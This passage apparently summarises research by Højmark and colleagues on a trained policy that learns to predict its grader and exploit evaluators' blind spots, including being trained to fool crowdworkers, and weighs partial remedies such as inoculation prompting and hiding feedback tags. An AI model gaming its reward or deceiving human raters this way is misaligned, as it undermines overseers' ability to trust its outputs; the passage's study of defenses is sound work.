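Højmark and colleagues measure the problem but don't offer a full solution. They argue that adding more varied training tasks may not help, because a policy that predicts its grader well will score highly on those too. They consider inoculation prompting only a partial remedy. For tagged feedback, one precaution would be to leave the tag out of the policy's prompt and have the reward model score every answer under the expert tag. The policy could still exploit the experts' blind spots, but it would not be trained to fool crowdworkers.
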